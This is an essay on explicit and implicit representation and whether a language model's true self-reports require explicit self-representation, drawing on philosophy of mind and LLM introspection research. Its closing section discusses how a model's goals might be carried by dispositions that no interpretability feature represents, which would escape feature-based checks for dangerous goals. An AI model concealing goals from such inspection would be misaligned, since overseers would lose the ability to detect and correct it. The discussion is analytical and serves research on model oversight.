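# Explicit and implicit representations in language models, and whether self-knowledge needs them

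## What explicit and implicit representation mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People can ask it about itself, for example whether it takes risks, whether it knows a certain fact, or what it is "thinking about". Its answer is a self-report, a statement about its own traits, states or behaviour, which may be true or false. A model has self-knowledge in a minimal sense if it can give true self-reports and its success is not luck. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over what more self-knowledge requires. Some hold that it requires an explicit representation of the model's own state, meaning an internal state that carries content in a form that later processing can read directly and use. Others think that true self-reports can arise without one, from the model's dispositions, its ability to simulate a speaker, or what it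 has learned about AI assistants in general. The information about the model may then be only implicit, meaning that the model has it through its construction or behaviour but has no internal state that represents it.

The distinction is older than language models, and philosophers developed much of it by discussing a chess program. In 1977 Daniel Dennett reviewed *The Language of Thought*, in which Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols. Dennett reported a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who had complained of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could expect to chase that queen around the board. But although the rival program had levels of explicit representation, nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The Stanford Encyclopedia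 of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* treats the passage as a widely cited objection to Fodor's view that to believe something is to have a mental symbol with that meaning, playing the right functional role.

### Information that a system does not represent

Dennett's case is interesting only if the program never forms an explicit goal of deploying the queen while it runs. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, began by noting that a program whose text never mentions the queen may still form such a goal. For example, a rule might make it deploy whichever piece it currently rates highest in certain circumstances, and those circumstances might usually arise in the opening. The program would then form the goal "deploy the queen" during play, and that goal would be an ordinary explicit representation. Cummins set this possibility aside and described three ways in which the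 advice about the queen could be in the system even if no such goal ever appears.

It could be in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Cummins's example is a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not have got there otherwise. Its memory need not hold any record of this. Now suppose that the chess program considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and turns to the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Suppose also that its routine for scoring moves rewards aggression, because the programmer wrote it with the middle and end of the game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few score well, and the program reaches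 the queen almost at once, even though the ordering seems likely to keep the queen at home. In effect, it has determined that only a queen move is acceptable, without any goal that mentions early deployment.

Information can also lie partly in a system's surroundings. Cummins compared this with directions to his house that consist of a few turns and a parked car as a landmark. The directions lead to one particular house, and they are wrong if they take a driver anywhere else, but no part of them states where the house is. To work out the location, someone has to drive the route or trace it on a map. In the chess version, the program follows some mediocre tactics for seizing the centre of the board. Good opponents respond in much the same way every time, and the program can then protect its knights only by bringing out its queen, although the tactics have nothing to do with the queen. Cummins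 remarked that getting the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

The case closest to language models concerns rules. A chess program may contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and still not represent it, because executing a rule differs from having it in memory to look up. A program that executes a rule has a disposition, just as a rubber band has a disposition to stretch when pulled. The program does represent the position of the pieces, because other instructions make it build and update a record of the board. The rule is also stored on disk, but the software that reads it there is the interpreter, a separate system that runs the chess program. The chess program has no access to that file, and if an engineer built the rule into a circuit, there would be no file at all.

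All three versions could lose their queens in the same way, and the designer's complaint would fit each of them, but each would need a different repair. The program with the misjudged scoring routine needs a new one. The program with the bad tactics needs new tactics, though its fault might never show against weak opponents. To fix the program that executes the rule, someone only has to delete a line. A description can therefore predict behaviour well without identifying what produces the behaviour or what would change it.

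Cummins denied that a program which merely executes the rule believes it. He held that a state must exist in the system at run time, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to assessment against evidence to count as belief or knowledge. He did not say that these conditions suffice. The record of the board can meet them, because the program uses a knight's position to work out its next move, and a program that learns could correct such records. The instruction about the queen meets none of them. No calculation takes it as an input, so nothing the program discovers about queens could count against it.

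Fodor's reply to Dennett is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor distinguished mental representations from the rules for manipulating them, and required a rule to be explicitly represented only where consulting it is a step in the process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". People who reason correctly seldom consult the laws of logic, and the chess machine never consults a rule about its queen. Fodor and Cummins could thus agree on what the machine explicitly represents. Cummins and Dennett disagree about how far we can describe the machine as "thinking" things it doesn't explicitly represent. Cummins accepted that such descriptions are common and useful, but he wanted to know, case by case, how they relate to what the system explicitly represents.

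### When information counts as explicit

On the classical view used so far, information is explicit if a symbol with the right content is present. This view has trouble with information that is present but hard to get at. The expression "the fifth root of 3125" and the numeral "5" both pick out the number 5, but a reader must do some arithmetic before the expression is of much use. Kirsh (1990), in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?*, described computation as the process of making implicit information explicit, and proposed that information is explicit if a system can use it immediately, without further computation. In a 2003 encyclopedia entry, Kirsh made explicitness a matter of degree, depending on how hard the information is to recover, and added that if recovery is prohibitively hard, the system need not represent the information at all, even implicitly. For example, the product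 of two enormous prime numbers determines those primes, but storing the product does not give a system the primes in any useful sense.

Kirsh measured "at once" by constant time, a computer science term for an operation whose number of steps does not grow with the size of the input. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) lists the resulting conditions. The system must be able to separate one symbol from another easily, and identifying a symbol and its meaning must be trivial. The system must also be able to read the symbol in constant time, within its span of attention. The information that the symbol makes explicit depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

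Hadley (1995), in *The “explicit-implicit” distinction*, objected that this standard is far too strict because it would exclude virtually every sentence of natural language from explicit representation. A reader has to work out the grammar of a sentence before using what it states, and longer sentences generally take more work. The standard would therefore exclude even a printed sentence such as "the queen should come out early", which is the clearest kind of explicit representation. Hadley also denied that ordinary intuitions about "explicit" and "implicit" are as inconsistent as Kirsh had claimed, and offered definitions meant to preserve most of them.

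The objection counts against the threshold more than against the idea of measuring how hard information is to use. Andy Clark kept that idea without the threshold. *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992) treats an inner code and the processing that works on it as inseparable, and Clark suggested two scales, how easily a system can use a piece of information and in how many different ways. Steiner thought this went too far in the other direction. The visual system holds intermediate results that only one process ever uses. These results are physically present and have causal effects, but they would fail a test of varied use. Worse, the test blurs the difference between information that a system could call up and information that it is using now. Knowledge stored in a neural network's connections would count as explicit even while idle.

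Steiner's own definition again requires a structure. A system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content occurs in it at that moment. Structures can be distinct even if they share neurons, as long as no two of them coincide completely. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also takes a middle position, combining a structural requirement with a continuous scale of explicitness. Some such mixture is sensible for language models, because requiring only a structure would include information that nothing downstream can extract, while requiring only that information be easy to use would include almost everything the model has ever learned. The definition given at the start therefore requires both that a state exists and that later processing can read it directly.

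### Representing something and being able to say it

Psychologists often call a person's knowledge explicit if the person can bring it to mind and put it into words. Explicit representation, by contrast, concerns the form a representation takes inside the system, and Steiner insists that this form does not settle whether the person can report the content, or the reverse. Most of what the visual system processes never becomes available for report, though the brain must carry it in some form. In priming experiments, seeing a word affects how fast people recognise it later, even when they make no deliberate effort to remember it. Steiner thinks the brain probably represents such contents explicitly, while the person knows them only implicitly. He distinguishes representations in the system from representations for the system.

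People can also believe something without having a representation with that content. Anyone asked whether there are elephants on Jupiter will promptly and confidently say no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to qualify Fodor's theory. It is implausible that people had a representation with this content before the question came up, but in a clear sense they already believed it. They form the thought when they need it, from other things they know. Once someone is answering, a representation of the content exists, if only in the spoken sentence, but the answer is not evidence that it existed earlier.

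A pocket calculator is a simpler example of the same point. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the example from Dennett, who later distinguished explicit representations from implicit ones, which follow logically from the explicit ones, and from tacit ones, which a system has because of how it is built. A calculator that shows 4 in reply to 2 + 2 has not looked the answer up, and it has no stored rules of arithmetic. It represents the question, the answer and some interim results, and its circuits carry out the arithmetic. Spitzer argues that the circuits count as representations because they carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of carrying it. Cummins would have said that the calculator has this information but does not represent it. The disagreement is partly about the word "representation". On both descriptions, the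 calculator can be right every time without any internal statement of the rules that later steps could consult. A language model's fluent and accurate answers, about itself or anything else, could be explained in the same way.

### What "explicit" comes to in a neural network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the current token with information from earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

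A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what each layer does. Training adjusts them little by little so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the text. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular text, including the vectors just described, so they change from one text to another.

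An activation vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as a vector with three entries is a point in ordinary space. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in such a space. For example, if the activations are h = (2, 1, 0) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), multiplying the entries pair by pair and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, which measures how strongly h points along v. If v is the direction for bread, then 2 is the amount of "bread" in the activations, though no single entry represents bread by itself. A later layer can make this measurement in one step, and so can a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. How strongly a successful probe supports claims about representation depends on how researchers test it.

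An experimenter can also use the direction as a steering vector, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Adding 3v to the example gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), and the measurement along v rises from 2 to 5. In a real model, the model may then write more about bread. Steering does not change the weights, and the effect ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to a trained model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A method that takes fewer computing resources leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, known as a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). Suppose that one step in a layer multiplies the activations h by a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. The adapter adds a correction, so that the output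 becomes Wh + BAh, where A and B are two thin tables whose narrow side, the rank, might be 8. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. At rank 1, the adapter adds one fixed direction, much as a steering vector does, except that the amount added depends on the input.

Weights resemble the instructions that the chess program executes. They determine how the model behaves, and the software that runs the model reads the weight file as data, but the model has no more access to that file than the chess program has to its own code. A single weight also contributes to many abilities, so the contents stored in the weights overlap. For that reason, Steiner does not count what a network stores in its connections as explicit. Activations resemble the chess program's record of the board. They exist at run time, they differ from case to case, and later layers compute with them.

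In a network, then, content is explicit when a pattern of activations carries it, later layers can read it in about one step, and their computation depends on it. The last condition serves the same purpose as Cummins's requirement that the content be available as a premise. A trace that no later layer uses is a poor candidate, even if an outside observer can decode it. Whether content is explicit may also change between layers. The tokens of "the fifth root of 3125" determine the answer from the start, but a direction for 5, if one forms, will form only after some layers of processing. Text can also hold explicit content, because when a model writes out an intermediate step, those tokens become input for everything that follows.

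Engineers might fine-tune a model to prefer risky bets. The new weights might only raise the probability of the riskier option whenever a choice comes up, in which case the preference for risk is implicit, like the rule about the queen. The same training might instead produce a direction that stands for something like "I take risks", which is active while the model chooses and available when someone asks it to describe itself. Nobody could tell which had happened by looking only at the model's choices.

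### Three things a model might know about itself

What a self-report requires also depends on its subject. Some self-reports concern fixed facts about the model, such as its name, the company that trained it, its training cutoff date, or how many layers it has. A model can learn these the way it learns the capital of France, from text in its training data or from its operator's instructions. It doesn't need to examine its internal states to know them, and an outsider with the same documents could know them equally well. However, the model must connect these facts to itself, because most text about language models describes other models.

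Behavioural tendencies, like caution, flattery or a taste for risk, show only over many cases. Suppose the chess program's designer adds a feature that prints "I bring my queen out early" whenever a user asks about its style. The sentence is true, but the program will keep printing it after someone fixes the fault. A better feature would count queen moves in a log of past games, as a spectator might, and its report would change once the log contained enough games played after the fix. A language model's self-report of a tendency could come from either kind of source, or from an internal state that also shapes the behaviour, and all three can produce the same words.

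Reports of current internal states concern the computation under way, such as which concept is active, whether the model is retrieving a fact or guessing, or whether an experimenter has just added a steering vector. In these cases the model may already have an explicit representation, for instance of bread. It is uncertain whether it also has a metarepresentation, a state that represents another representation and stands for something like "I am thinking of bread". The model might not need a metarepresentation to produce that sentence, because a strong bread direction makes the word "bread" more probable in almost any sentence, including one that begins "I am thinking of".

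Some questions belong to more than one of these groups. "Do you know the capital of Mongolia?" is about a tendency, since it concerns a lasting ability to give the right answer. But the model's best evidence about whether it has that ability may be whether the city's name is represented in its activations as it replies.

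## The view that self-knowledge needs an explicit representation

On one long-standing view, knowing about a mental state requires a second state that represents the first. A model that writes "I am thinking of bread" only because a bread direction in its activations makes the word "bread" more likely would therefore not know what it is thinking.

### Inner sense and higher-order thought

John Locke wrote in 1690 that people can perceive the operations of their own minds, through a faculty enough like the senses to be called "internal Sense". In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong developed this idea into a theory of the brain and described introspection as a "self-scanning process". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), Armstrong stressed that a pain and the awareness of that pain are distinct states. The pain normally causes the awareness, but this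 process can fail, so people can be wrong about their own minds much as they can be wrong about what they see.

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, described a mechanism that could do the scanning. They pictured the mind as a set of boxes, including a "Belief Box" for representations that a person treats as true and a "Desire Box" for representations of things the person wants. A Monitoring Mechanism copies a representation from the Belief Box, inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back into the Belief Box. Someone who believes that it is raining then also believes that they believe this. Nichols and Stich thought that such a mechanism would be trivial to implement and need no understanding of psychology.

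Nichols and Stich were arguing against the "theory theory", which holds that people learn about their own minds as they learn about other people's, by applying a theory of how minds work to what they observe and remember. They objected that people can report their thoughts accurately even while sitting still. In one experiment, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. An observer could have learned very little from their outward behaviour, but afterwards they reported having run through a stretch of the alphabet, and their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they recalled.

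Nichols and Stich held that people use the theory to explain their own mental states, but not to detect them. In another experiment, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo they had been told would cause palpitations. Most denied that the pill had made any difference. On Nichols and Stich's account, these people made a mistake in reasoning about the causes of their behaviour, the same kind of mistake they would make about a stranger.

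The mechanism has to write "I believe" in front of some representations and "I desire" in front of others. But a representation is a belief because of its causes and the way the mind uses it, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a simple copying device could not detect such facts.

David Rosenthal replaced the inner scan with a higher-order thought, so that a person is aware of being in a state by having a thought that they are in it. One reason to prefer this, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that no sense exists for perceiving mental states, so talk of perceiving them may be little more than a metaphor. Armstrong and Rosenthal both wanted to explain consciousness. As *Higher-order theories of consciousness* puts it, both relied on the principle that a state is conscious only if one is in some way aware of being in it. Someone can accept their account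 of that awareness and leave open whether it makes anything conscious.

### Content, attitude and self

*A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (Dienes and Perner, 1998) shows what the Monitoring Mechanism has to add. "I know that this is a cat" has a content (this is a cat), an attitude (knowing) and a holder of the attitude (I). A person who sees a cat needs to represent only the content. The content counts as knowledge rather than a wish because the mind uses it as a record of how things are, and it is that person's knowledge because that person has it. The attitude and the self are therefore implicit, because facts about them must hold for the content to be known but no state represents those facts. For Dienes and Perner, something is explicit only if the system could also go into a contrasting state, so a system that cannot mark a content as a mere guess does not explicitly represent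 that it knows.

The content itself can be more or less explicit, as their example of a memory experiment shows. A person reads a list of words that includes "butter", and may store only the word in memory. The word then comes to mind more easily, so the person is more likely to say "butter" when asked to name dairy products. But the person cannot recall whether "butter" was on the list, because nothing in memory connects the word with the list.

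A fuller memory represents "butter" as having occurred on that list. The person can now search for it deliberately, though the answer is still an educated guess. If the memory also represents the occurrence as a fact, the person can give a considered judgement. If it represents the time, the person can place the event in the past. These details are all still part of the memory's content.

According to Dienes and Perner, to make the attitude explicit, the mind must represent that it has the representation, that the representation is accurate, that it treats the representation as accurate, and that a reliable process produced it. Representing these facts gives "there is knowledge that 'butter' was on the list". Adding the self gives "I know that 'butter' was on the list", and a person who also represents the source can add "because I saw it there".

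Dienes and Perner argue that, within a single representation, each level requires the ones below it. Nobody can represent "I know that 'butter' was on the list" without representing that it was on the list. But a lower level can be represented without the higher ones, which is why the bread example is a problem. Like the barest memory of "butter", an active bread direction makes a word more likely, but it doesn't represent the "I" or the thinking in "I am thinking of bread".

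### Four criteria for a model's report

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, included a similar requirement in a definition of introspective awareness for language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

The description must be accurate. Models fail this requirement when they claim knowledge they lack or misdescribe how they did a calculation.

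A self-report must also be grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state it describes and would have changed if the state had been different. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say so because its developers trained it to, not because it has inspected its own architecture.

The third criterion, internality, requires that the route from the state to the description not pass through text the model has already produced. Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards some concept, and after a few sentences the model remarks that it seems obsessed with that concept. The remark is accurate and depends on the steering, but the model could have worked it out by reading its own sentences, as any other reader could.

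Lindsey's last criterion is metacognitive representation. The report must come from an internal representation of the state as a thought, something like "a thought about love", which forms before or during the report. A variant of the bread example fails this criterion. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about, and an experimenter stimulates it so that it tends to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. This report is accurate, grounded and internal, but Lindsey denies that it shows awareness, because the model did not recognize its own state until it completed the sentence.

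Lindsey did not demonstrate such representations directly and called this an important limitation. Lindsey gathered indirect evidence by asking models whether they noticed an unexpected thought, so that a bias towards one word could not by itself produce the answer. Lindsey argued that a model must in some way represent that something unusual has happened if it is to answer "yes" only when there is something to notice. Lindsey also allowed that the model might represent only that the thought was unusual, and not the whole thought.

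That concession weakens the evidence. Dienes and Perner warn that two separate representations, one with an explicit attitude and one that carries only a property, do not make a single representation with both. A model might have one state that registers an oddity and another that makes the word "love" more likely. Together these could produce "Yes, I notice a thought about love", even though no state in the model represents a thought about love. The first state might also register only that something is odd, not that the oddity is in the model's own processing.

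### Why access to hidden states may not be enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard with two requirements. They address claims that models have a dedicated capacity, beyond ordinary processing, to inspect their own hidden states (activations).

The first is privileged access, an advantage that a model has in knowing about itself over an outsider with the same evidence and similar computing power. In one kind of test, a model reads a text t and predicts a label y that experimenters compute from the model's hidden states h(t). Singh and colleagues require the mutual information I(t; y) to be low and I(h(t); y) to be high. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the label might be "1" whenever the activations exceed some value along a chosen direction. If that direction tracks whether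 a story describes wrongdoing, anyone who reads the story can predict the label, and a model that predicts it may only be judging the story. An outsider can learn almost nothing about the label from the story if the direction is arbitrary. Singh and colleagues argue that some published experiments of this kind fail the requirement.

Taken literally, the formula cannot be satisfied in an ordinary run. The text determines a fixed model's hidden states, which in turn determine the label, so I(t; y) cannot be lower than I(h(t); y). The requirement makes sense if it concerns what an outsider without the model's weights could learn to predict, which is how Singh and colleagues explain it. The problem also disappears when an experimenter adds a steering vector, because the text alone no longer determines the hidden states.

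Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough. They compare such tasks with sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. The model has to compute the label from its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representations of sentiment. A label that experimenters define by a direction in the hidden states requires the same kind of computation. That label seems private only because people outside the model cannot easily read those states.

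They conclude that introspection in the strong sense must be a second-order process, meaning a computation that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. The input has to represent the earlier computation itself, not just carry its result. Every layer of a language model after the first works on the results of earlier layers, so if using those results were enough, the sentiment label would qualify. "This review is positive" is about the review, whereas "I have classified this review as positive, but I may have missed the sarcasm" is partly about the classifying.

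To tell the two apart, Singh and colleagues draw on research on people. People who do equally well on a task can differ greatly in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. Disrupting certain prefrontal regions can impair people's judgement of their own accuracy without making them less accurate. A first-order failure produces a wrong answer, while a second-order failure produces a right answer with misplaced confidence. Singh and colleagues want comparable evidence from inside models, such as an intervention that disrupts a model's reports about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. They hold that purely behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence.

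Such a separation would be strong evidence of a second-order process, but failing to find one would prove little, because a network might use the same components to classify a review and to represent that it has done so. Some philosophers think this overlap makes self-knowledge secure. Tyler Burge pointed out that a person who judges "I am thinking of a banana" thereby thinks of a banana, so the judgement contains the thought it is about. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the content, attitude and self are all explicit here, although no separate process has detected the thought. An explicit representation of oneself and a distinct monitoring process are therefore different requirements, and the evidence Singh and colleagues ask for bears on the second.

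### What an explicit state makes possible

The main positive argument for the view is that explicit knowledge is more useful. Dienes and Perner illustrate this with two ways of giving a computer the knowledge that all humans are mortal. A programmer can store it as a general statement, or write a procedure that adds "is mortal" to the record of every human the system encounters. The procedure is faster because it doesn't have to search a database. But unlike a stored statement, it doesn't let the system consider the rule without applying it, suppose for the sake of argument that the rule is false, or check it against other evidence. Negative feedback can make the procedure less likely to run next time, but it doesn't change the conclusions already drawn.

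Dienes and Perner see a similar limit in people. In one memory test, people must complete the beginnings of words without using any word from a list they studied earlier. If someone has retained only the word "butter", they may still give it as an answer, because nothing marks it as a word from the list. The memory affects the answer, but the person cannot use it to follow the instruction.

The same reasoning applies to a model fine-tuned to prefer risky bets. Suppose someone asks it how to invest a relative's pension. If the model represents "I take risks", it can combine this with the fact that the relative cannot afford a loss, and discount its first suggestion. It could also mention the tendency in a conversation unlike any in its training, or revise the representation after making a run of cautious choices. If training has only raised the probability of risky options, the model has no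 such representation to combine with other facts or revise.

An explicit representation does not provide these benefits by itself. Nichols and Stich hold that the Monitoring Mechanism works in young children before they understand much about minds, and that the representations it produces "can't do much" at that stage. A child may represent "I want the ball" but be unable to infer what it would do if it believed the ball was in the next room, because that inference requires the same general knowledge of minds that the child uses to understand other people. A model with a state for "I take risks" would likewise need knowledge of what risk-takers tend to do to draw such inferences.

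### What reads the representation

An old objection to inner-sense theories is that they lead to a regress. If knowing a state requires a second state that represents it, something must read the second state. If the reader has to know the second state, it will need a third state, and so on.

According to Closer to Truth's *Armstrong's Higher-Order Perception Theory*, Armstrong replies that the scanning needs no inner spectator. One process in the brain registers information about another, as the senses register information about the body and its surroundings. The monitoring state may itself be monitored by a further process, but it doesn't have to be, because it need not be conscious.

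Dienes and Perner's analysis explains how the series can stop. When a person represents "I know that this is a cat", that whole representation also counts as knowledge because of how the mind uses it, so it needs no further label. Similarly, a later layer in a language model "reads" a direction only in the sense that the layer's computation depends on it.

This answers the regress, but it requires the view's defenders to accept that the top state in the series counts as knowledge although nothing represents it as knowledge. They can therefore no longer argue that a system must represent itself as knowing everything it knows. They have to argue that knowledge about oneself, in particular, requires a state whose content is about oneself.

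### How much self-knowledge the argument covers

This is doubtful for some self-knowledge. A model that learned from its training data that it is a transformer gives a true answer, and not by luck, but the answer fails Lindsey's grounding criterion. A model that reads a log of its past bets and concludes that it takes risks fails the internality criterion, but the log is good evidence of a tendency, and people often learn about their own characters this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers do not think that people can introspect character traits as they introspect their thoughts. Lindsey's criteria define only awareness of internal states, and Lindsey does not claim that they cover everything a model could know about itself. Singh and colleagues also limit the scope of their argument. They acknowledge a weaker notion, on which a system learns about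 itself by the same inferences it applies to others, and call it "comparatively cheap to satisfy".

The view is more plausible for reports of current states. In Lindsey's example, the model's answer depends on its own state, but it would probably also have said "love" if asked what the user was thinking about. To answer the two questions differently, and to say "no" when the idea of love comes only from the user's message, the model needs internal states that distinguish these cases. That is close to what Dienes and Perner mean by making the self and the attitude explicit. Reliably answering many different questions about what is going on inside the model probably requires such states, though producing a single correct sentence does not.

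François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states for use in controlling its behaviour. The system need not represent these states as mental. *Missing the Subject* argues that this definition also covers ordinary self-regulation in systems that clearly do not introspect. According to the paper, introspection requires a subject that persists through the process and cannot be mistaken about whose state it is reporting, and current language models have no such subject. If that is right, an explicit representation would not be enough for introspection, even if it were necessary.

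When the representation has to exist also matters. Dienes and Perner adopt a version of higher-order theory from the philosopher Peter Carruthers that requires only the potential to form a higher-order thought. They add that someone who represents "it is a fact that the banana is yellow" can often move straight to "I know that the banana is yellow", with no earlier state about knowing. A language model could do something similar in writing. Once it has written "I take risks", it can use those words in later steps, combine them with information about pensions, and change its advice, even if the sentence came from a bare disposition. Lindsey would not count this as introspection, because the model would have had no such self-knowledge before it wrote the sentence. An earlier internal state would have let the model correct its advice without first writing about itself.

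## The view that true self-reports can arise without one

On the opposing view, a model can describe itself correctly without first representing any state of its own. Defenders of this view can agree that an explicit self-representation would be useful, but they deny that a true answer shows the model has one, because other processes can produce the same words.

Suppose engineers have fine-tuned a model to prefer risky bets. A user describes a choice between a certain £60 and a coin toss that pays £100 for heads and nothing for tails, and asks, "Would you take the gamble?" The toss pays £50 on average, so most cautious agents would refuse it. This model would accept, so the true answer is "yes". The model could reach an answer by judging the bet, trying out the choice, repeating a description it has learned, or interpreting its own past behaviour, but not all of these methods lead to "yes".

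### Judging the bet

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that people often answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. If someone asked Evans whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would consider the same facts he would use to answer whether there would be one. Philosophers call this method transparency, because the person looks through the belief to its subject. Robert Gordon described a similar procedure, which he called an ascent routine. A person who wants to know whether they believe a statement asks whether it is true, and if the answer is yes, they put "I believe that" in front of the statement.

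The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) points out that Evans did little to explain why the resulting statements count as knowledge. Alex Byrne offers an explanation in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), treating the method as an inference from "p" to "I believe that p". Anyone who makes this inference reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise. This holds even though the inference looks like terrible reasoning, since the fact that it will rain is hardly evidence that anyone believes it will.

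The inference can reach a true conclusion even when the premise is false. Someone might believe that they will meet a beautiful stranger only because a fortune-teller said so. The belief is baseless, but if they infer from it that they believe it, they are right about their own mind. Byrne concedes that this does not prove the conclusion is knowledge, but he thinks it answers the main objections to a method that people evidently use.

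The method uses only the abilities that people use to learn about everything else, so it needs no inner scanner. As evidence, Byrne notes that nobody seems to reason normally about the world but have to learn about their own mind as an outsider would. If self-knowledge depended on a separate faculty, that faculty should sometimes fail on its own.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of being asked how you would answer if asked whether Lincoln was the 14th president of the United States. To reply correctly, you only need to know that he wasn't. A model that answers this way explicitly represents something about Lincoln, but nothing about its own beliefs until it writes its reply.

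The gamble is harder because the question is about a choice. Byrne suggests that people can learn what they want by considering what is desirable, so the model might assess whether the coin toss is the better option. It compares £50 with £60 and writes "No, I wouldn't." The model has judged the bet reasonably, but its self-report is false.

Byrne himself rejects the inference from "this is the best option" to "I intend to do it". Someone can know that going to a dinner party is the best option but be too listless to intend to go. Someone can also intend to pour the vodka before the orange juice while thinking either order is equally good. Byrne proposes instead that people infer "I intend to do it" from "I will do it", unless they think their prediction rests on evidence, as when a marathon runner expects to wear down their shoes but does not intend to. This proposal does not help with the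 gamble, because the model would first have to know that it will take the bet.

*Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (Gertler, 2011) describes a person with the same problem. Nick grew up believing that spilled salt brings bad luck. He now knows the evidence is against it, so when he considers whether spilling salt is dangerous, he concludes that it isn't and reports that he doesn't believe it is. But whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and has to drop a few grains over his shoulder. Gertler argues that he still has the superstitious belief. Even if we called it a habit instead, his report would be a poor guide to what he does.

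Transparency can also create the belief it reports. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you may look out of the window and form a belief you did not have when they asked. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by wiggling them. Byrne replies that the method was never meant to reveal earlier beliefs. This limit is serious for a language model, because a user who asks about the gamble probably wants to know what the model does in other conversations, where it may not stop to calculate.

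### Trying out the choice

Gertler suggests a better method for Nick. He could imagine salt falling from a shaker in his hand, notice the foreboding and the urge to reach for a pinch, and conclude that he is still superstitious. He would be simulating his own response, without having to consider whether spilling salt is dangerous. Psychologists have found suggestive evidence that people can detect motives they were unaware of by vividly imagining a situation and attending to how it would make them feel.

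A language model could do something similar with little extra machinery. The description of the gamble would trigger much the same processing as a real offer, the fine-tuned weights would favour the coin toss, and the model would report that result as "Yes, I'd take it." It would explicitly represent the two options and, by the end, the preferred one. It would also have to represent the offer as hypothetical, or it might place the bet instead of answering. But this is a fact about the offer, and nothing in the process has to represent a liking for risk.

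The answer still depends on the model's disposition. If engineers retrained the model to be cautious, the same process would produce "no", with no stored description to update. The report could therefore meet three of Lindsey's criteria by being accurate, grounded and internal. It would lack only the representation of the state as the model's own.

A simulation can mislead if the imagined case differs from the real one. The word "gamble" might make the model more cautious than the word "investment" would, or the real offer might come after a series of losses that the user did not mention. A single simulation also produces only one choice, so a model that accepts such bets seven times in ten would answer "yes" in about seven conversations out of ten, although the best answer would be "usually". The result does not explain the choice, which could come from a liking for risk or from a mistake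 in arithmetic. Experiments that compare models' self-predictions with outsiders' predictions could test whether models simulate themselves at all.

People can also use simulation to understand others, by imagining themselves in another person's position. This works best if the two make decisions in similar ways. A language model has learned to continue text by many different people, so it may be able to simulate how any of them would make a decision, and the difficulty is then to simulate how it would make the decision itself.

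### Dispositions that no feature stands for

Simulation would be especially valuable if a model did not explicitly represent its dispositions. Interpretability researchers have found many features, which are directions in a network's activations that represent recognisable concepts. Some hoped to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous goals. This would work only if every goal had a feature.

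Dennett's idea of tacit representation, which the pocket calculator illustrated, gives a reason for doubt. Spitzer also applies it to the female cricket, which finds a male of her species by his song. One of her breathing tubes is especially good at transmitting songs at the right frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and move towards it. She reliably finds a mate this way without any map or plan, and doesn't need to recognise the song or work out where it comes from.

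The same can be true of far more capable systems. A chess program may keep a record of the board, but it still has to choose a move, and at some point it must do so without consulting anything further. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because the search found better results on average, researchers may be able to find a state that registers the choice, but there may be no state that represents the reason for it.

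A language model might likewise pursue a goal through many small dispositions, none of which represents the goal. The argument shows only that this is possible. Researchers have found directions for many concepts, including one that affects whether a model refuses a request, so a liking for risk might have a direction too.

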